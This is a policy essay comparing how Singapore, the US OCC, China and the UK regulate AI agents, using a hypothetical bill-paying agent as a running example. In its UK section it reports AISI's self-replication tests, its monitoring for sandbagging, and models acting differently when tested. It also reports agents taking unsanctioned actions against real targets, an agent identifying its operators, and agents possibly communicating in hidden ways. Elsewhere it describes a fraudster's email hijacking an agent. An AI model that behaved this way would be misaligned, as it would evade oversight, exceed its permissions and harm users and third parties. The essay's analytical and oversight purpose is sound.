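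This is a reasonable way to ration attention, but the result depends on the scores. Dayos puts password resets in the group with the least oversight because it considers them minor and fully reversible. If an impostor obtained a reset, however, the company could restore the password but not recover whatever the impostor had copied in the meantime. A regulator with power to inspect the system might question that score, but under a voluntary framework nobody is required to.

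GovTech found another way to reduce the burden on reviewers. It let its coding agents run some commands without asking for permission, as long as they ran them in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the damage they can do. That works for code because engineers can test it before releasing it. It would not help much with the bills agent, because a payment has to take effect outside the sandbox.

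IMDA can't use the framework to penalise a company that ignores it. The advice may still gain some force through contracts, since IMDA advises companies that buy agents to agree terms on security, performance and data protection with the supplier, and to reconsider the purchase if there are gaps. A bank can insist on such terms, but a consumer who downloads an agent to handle her bills has to accept whatever terms the company offers, so she depends most on the company's goodwill.

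The best argument for the framework is that officials can correct it quickly. Four months after the launch, version 1.5 covered systems of several agents, added third-party products to the risk factors and introduced the checks on override rates. The OpenClaw study came out six months after OpenClaw itself. The EU, meanwhile, had to postpone its binding duties for agents used in recruitment. A legislature that had fixed a list of controls in January 2026 would already have needed to amend it. Speed matters less for basic protections that are unlikely to change, such as a spending limit for payment agents. A government could make those binding and leave the technical details to guidance.

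### US bank examiners

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. In April 2026 the OCC (2026) revised its guidance on the models banks use, but left out generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", as American Banker noted in *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026). On 4 November the OCC (2026) issued a guide for bank examiners that fills much of that gap. The guide follows a recent executive order in using the term "super intelligence" for what most people call AI.

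The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category, because AI can add to risks that banks already manage, such as operational and credit risk. It still gives considerable weight to autonomy. Banks may classify a use of AI by its potential consequences, how much agency they give it and how closely people oversee it, more than by how sophisticated the technology is. A simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may therefore present more risk than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Singapore's framework covers only agents built on generative models, so it would exclude the rules-based agent.

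The guide sets no enforceable standards, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). But a bank may still have to explain its choices to an examiner who is using the guide. The summary adds that a bank's plans for handling failures may cover outside agents that reach it through its normal channels. The bills agent would be one of these, since it belongs to the customer but sends orders to the bank.

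### China's move towards binding rules

China has gone furthest towards treating agents as a separate subject of regulation. On 8 May 2026, three government bodies issued Implementation Opinions on agents, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026). The Opinions define agents as systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official attributed risks such as privacy leaks and unauthorised actions to agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions.

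The opinions call for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those an agent may make alone. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where companies may use agents and to apply measures such as testing and product recalls. Agents for office work and entertainment will rely more on self-assessment and industry rules. Most of these provisions direct officials to develop rules later. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls the document guidelines, while Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) calls it high-level opinions.

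More specific measures soon followed in China. In June, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reported on a national standard that gives agents digital identities. In November, Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and others joined a state research institute in a voluntary pact on matters such as security and user protection, according to *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

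China also has binding rules, in force since 15 July, for AI that imitates a human personality and offers continuing emotional interaction. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable customised humanlike "agents" before the rules took effect. But the rules exclude work assistants that offer no such interaction, according to *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (Hong Kong China News Agency, 2026). They regulate artificial companions, some of which are called "agents", and would not cover the bills agent.

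A notice that China's industry ministry published on 6 November 2026 comes closest to a binding rule specifically for agents. It applies to phones, tablets, wearables and similar devices with pre-installed agents (Zhou, 2026, *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*). The ministry is adding risk assessment and more detailed requirements to the process that controls which devices can connect to telecom networks. The notice covers the agent's permissions, data security and performance of tasks. Companies must prepare a plan and obtain an expert assessment before offering users an online update to these agents.

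The ministry has avoided much of the difficulty of defining an agent by attaching the rules to devices it already controls. The drawback is that coverage depends on how the agent reaches its user. The notice would cover a phone sold with the bills agent installed, but probably not the same agent running on a company's servers and opened in a laptop's browser, even though it could make the same payments.

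## The UK: measuring autonomy, applying existing law

The UK has no general AI law like the EU's. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023, tests what the most advanced models can do, but it can't fine companies or order them to withdraw models. Regulators can impose penalties, but only under existing laws, most of which predate agents.

### How AISI measures autonomy

AISI measures autonomy by giving a model tools and a task, then checking whether it can finish without human help. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* divides these tasks into three groups. Precursor tasks test skills a model would need before it could do something dangerous on its own. Simplified AI research tasks test whether a model can do some of the work of building better AI, because models that did this well could greatly speed up AI development. Simplified self-replication tasks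 test the steps a model would have to take to copy itself onto other computers.

A self-replicating model would need to obtain its own weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model), find computing power, copy itself there and keep its access. AISI tests all four stages with tasks such as buying computing power from a cloud provider or passing the identity checks that financial services require.

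Each model usually attempts each task ten times. If it succeeds three times, it scores 30% on that task, and AISI averages the scores across all the tasks. This average doesn't show how consistently a model performs each task. A model that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails the others scores 50%, as does one that succeeds half the time on every task. A company could build a useful product on the first model by avoiding the tasks it fails, but the second is too unreliable for work such as managing a bank account.

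In late 2023, the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time on software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour. By mid-2025 they succeeded over 40% of the time. On 11 self-replication tasks, the best model from early 2023 scored below 5%, and by summer 2025 two models scored above 60%. AISI still considered models unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions. They were best at obtaining money and computing power but struggled with the later stages of replication. A real attempt would also have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. For example, a model with an independent 60% chance at each of four stages would complete all of them about 13% of the time.

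These figures are more than a year old, and AISI's later results show faster progress. The 2025 report estimated that the length of the cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026, AISI had found that this length was doubling every few months and that the doubling had sped up over time. In 2025, models rarely got past the early steps of simulated attacks on computer networks, but by spring 2026 two models had completed one of these simulations from start to finish.

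The scores also depend on how AISI sets up the test. Better scaffolding raised one leading model's score on cybersecurity tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. In 2026, AISI found that giving agents more computing power changed both their measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. A law that set a threshold for autonomy would therefore have to specify the scaffolding and the computing budget as well as the tasks. Otherwise a company could stay below the threshold by testing its model with poor scaffolding.

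AISI's most relevant work for the email-and-bills agent is a survey of over 1,000 public servers that connect agents to financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new servers increasingly let agents make transactions, such as asset transfers, as well as read data. This is mainly an expansion of action-space, though AISI describes it as a rise in autonomy, because the servers determine what an agent can do, not how often a person must approve it. The survey covered only public listings and did not check whether the tools worked as their publishers described.

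### Behaviour that nobody asked for

A model may be able to do something dangerous without ever trying to. In its 2025 report, AISI found no evidence that models spontaneously attempted to replicate themselves or chose to "sandbag", meaning deliberately underperform on a test. It used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 test transcripts for sandbagging. In a few cases, models recognised that they were being tested and acted differently. The sandbagging result is only modestly reassuring, because the monitor could miss a model that did not state its intentions.

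It also turned out to cover only part of the problem. In August 2026, AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* attributed most of this to an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and a smaller part to one running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were trying to complete AISI's challenge by means it had not approved.

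AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a consumer product would act. However, the same tendency has appeared in simulations. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Agents can also learn more than their operators intend. In April, AISI put OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Singapore had studied, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of its research history. An agent with access to somebody's inbox would have far more information to draw on.

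In May 2026, AISI published a report on how oversight of AI systems could weaken as the systems become more capable. A separate AISI report in December, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

AISI's findings have no direct legal consequences. In the EU, the Commission can consider a model's autonomy when deciding whether the model poses systemic risk, but a high score on AISI's tests places no new duty on a British or American developer. AISI's access to unreleased models also seems to depend on cooperation. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, the UK's AI minister said that the government had been working with AI companies and the US government to "retain" that access (Narayan, 2026).

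### Five levels of autonomy

The members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) are the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commission (ICO), which covers data protection, and Ofcom, which covers communications. Its March 2026 foresight paper is the regulators' fullest account of what agents are and what could go wrong with them, but it is not a statement of any member's current or future policy.

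The law firm Ashurst lists the paper's five levels of autonomy as tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor. A tool might summarise a document. Once someone has authorised it, an operator handles a limited process, such as submitting expense claims, from start to finish. Collaborators and autonomous actors start and coordinate work with very little human approval. The table shows how the bills agent might work at each level.

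| Level | What the bills agent might do |
|---|---|
| Tool | Summarises a bill when the user asks |
| Assistant | Finds the bills that are due and prepares payments for her to send |
| Operator | Pays regular bills itself, within limits she has set |
| Collaborator | Notices that her energy tariff is expensive and arranges a switch with a supplier's agent, asking her only about the final choice |
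| Autonomous actor | Runs the household's finances and decides for itself what needs doing |

In March, the DRCF placed most products at the assistant or operator level and considered the top two levels largely theoretical. A tool that only summarises bills would not meet the DRCF's own definition of an agent, so the scale starts with ordinary software.

Ashurst expects a product's regulatory implications to grow with its level of autonomy, and contrasts a tool that summarises a document with an operator that triggers payments and shares personal data. But the operator has wider permissions as well as more autonomy, and the permissions may matter more. An operator that can pay only three approved suppliers, up to £100 each, could do less damage than an assistant that reads every email its user has received. Singapore assesses action-space and autonomy separately, which would be more useful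 to a company deciding which safeguards to build.

### Larger risks and possibly new ones

The DRCF expects agents to share all the risks of other AI, increase some of them, and perhaps create new ones, but it doesn't clearly sort its examples into these groups. It thinks agents could become harder to understand, especially when several work together, so a customer may struggle to contest an agent's refusal of a refund. It also expects agents to amplify generative AI's existing cybersecurity risks and introduce new ones.

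Some of the other concerns it raises are familiar from competition law. Users may find it hard to leave an agent, and its developer may have undisclosed partnerships that influence what it recommends. These problems could be worse with agents than with websites. After two years, the bills agent would have a record of its user's suppliers, habits and passwords, and moving all of that to a rival could be much more trouble than trying a different price comparison site.

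Groups of agents remain the most likely source of new risks, and the DRCF warns that agents may develop hidden ways to communicate. This would be hard to detect or to blame on any one company. A regulator that investigates one firm at a time might examine every agent in the group and find nothing wrong.

Cybersecurity agencies are more willing to call some risks new. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* summarises international guidance that lists many familiar risks, such as weak access control, and a set of new ones that arise partly because agents can interpret instructions in unexpected ways. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in August that the risks increase as agents become more autonomous, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). The centre told organisations to limit agents' access, monitor them and keep the ability to shut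 them down.

All four DRCF members agree that agents "do not fall outside existing UK regimes", and that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation behind it. The DRCF does not conclude that new risks require a new legal category.

### From a discussion paper to demands on companies

The regulators became more insistent in the autumn. On 8 October, the ICO announced that ten large AI developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, had changed how they handle personal data or promised to. The ICO had also contacted several developers after reports that agents were getting round safeguards (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns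 to AI agents*).

The ICO also opened a call for evidence on agents and data protection, which closed on 20 November. It is working towards a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Courts have to take such a code into account where it is relevant, so it would carry more weight than Singapore's voluntary framework, though a company would not break UK data protection law merely by departing from it.

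On 30 October, the DRCF published its joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. On 16 November, its members wrote to the Chancellor, two other cabinet ministers and the AI minister. The DRCF (2026) says the letter gives an update on the regulators' work and sets out what they expect from companies bringing these agents to market. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the regulators' complaint in the letter that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators".

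That complaint points to a weakness in relying on existing law. Companies need a regulator's permission for some activities, such as certain payment services, but for most of what an agent does, UK law does not require them to clear the product with regulators first. If a company doesn't approach regulators, they may learn how its agent works only after customers start to complain.

The FCA followed on 24 November with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. This wider scope matters because the company behind a popular agent may never have dealt with a financial regulator.

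### How UK law applies to the bills agent

The bills agent would involve at least three of the four regulators. The ICO would be interested in the agent's access to the inbox, because data protection law requires organisations to use only the personal data they need for a particular purpose. An agent that pays bills needs to read messages from suppliers but not letters from the user's doctor. Heaton notes that when a business uses an agent, that business is mainly responsible for personal data, not the company that built the tool. Data protection law exempts purely personal use, so the company that offers a consumer agent would be responsible instead.

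The CMA enforces consumer law, which prohibits misleading claims and unfair contract terms. If the company advertised that its users would "never miss a bill again" and the agent missed several, the CMA could act without having to decide how autonomous the agent was. It could also challenge a term that made the user pay for every mistake.

The FCA first considers whether the company needs authorisation. A company that offers to start payments from a customer's account at another bank normally needs it under the Payment Services Regulations 2017. The developer of an agent that reads bills and tells the user what she owes would probably fall outside those rules. It is less clear whether they cover the developer of a "computer use" agent that logs in to the bank's website and clicks through the payment as the user would, because the developer could argue that it supplies only software and that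 the user makes the payment. If the company is an authorised financial firm, the FCA's Consumer Duty already requires it to work towards good outcomes for its customers, whether it uses an agent or a call centre.

Suppose a fraudster's email then tricks the agent into paying him and attaching a bank statement. The ICO could investigate the leaked statement under existing data security rules. It is less clear whether the user could get her money back. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse many victims of payment scams, but the rules cover people whom a fraudster has deceived into paying. Here the fraudster deceived the agent, and the user may never have seen the email. She could argue that deceiving her agent amounts to deceiving her. If that failed, her claim would again depend on the unsettled question of whether she had authorised the payment.

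### Whether existing law is enough

New guidance is consistent with the claim that existing law applies. Regulators often explain how old duties apply to new products, and the ICO's code would do the same with more legal weight. The claim is also correct, if limited, since a company should not escape its duties by delegating a task to software.

But a law that applies to agents may still be unclear or leave people unprotected. The ICO's call for evidence suggests that the regulator does not yet know how well companies can control their agents. Guidance can resolve some uncertainty, but if the reimbursement rules do not cover a customer's case, the rules would have to change before her bank had to reimburse her.

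Ministers have accepted that existing law may be insufficient for the most serious failures. Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as health, energy and water, could better address AI cyber risks and loss of control. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes loss of control as autonomous systems evading human oversight. The government is also looking at ways to identify and report near misses, and is preparing a response to incidents in which agents cause serious harm. It expects such incidents to unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies it usually plans for.

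An amendment followed on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it would help the government find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with secondary legislation and an industry consultation to follow. The UK is therefore adding to the law where agents might disrupt a hospital or a power company, while relying on existing law for agents that handle consumers' money. Those priorities are sensible if the consumer rules work, but the fraudulent payment above suggests that at least one of those rules needs attention too.

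### Agents that use public services

The regulators concentrate on companies and their customers. Tom Loosemore, who helped set up the UK's Government Digital Service, complains that, as far as he knows, no senior figure in government has published a position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. Narayan's October statement dealt with cyber attacks and serious incidents, not with agents that fill in government forms.

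Loosemore argues that public services need their own rules because everyone relies on them and mistakes can have serious consequences. He does not want the norms for agents in public services to become a subset of the norms for online shopping. He expects technology companies to shape the norms for public services in their own interests if the government waits.

His argument is persuasive. If the bills agent buys the wrong printer, its user can usually return it and shop elsewhere next time. If she asks the same agent to claim a benefit and it misstates her income, she may have to repay money or be accused of fraud, and she cannot take her claim elsewhere. Departments will have to decide whether an agent may log in as the citizen, which declarations she must make herself and how she can correct its mistakes. Consumer law does not cover these questions, because she is not buying anything from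 the department.
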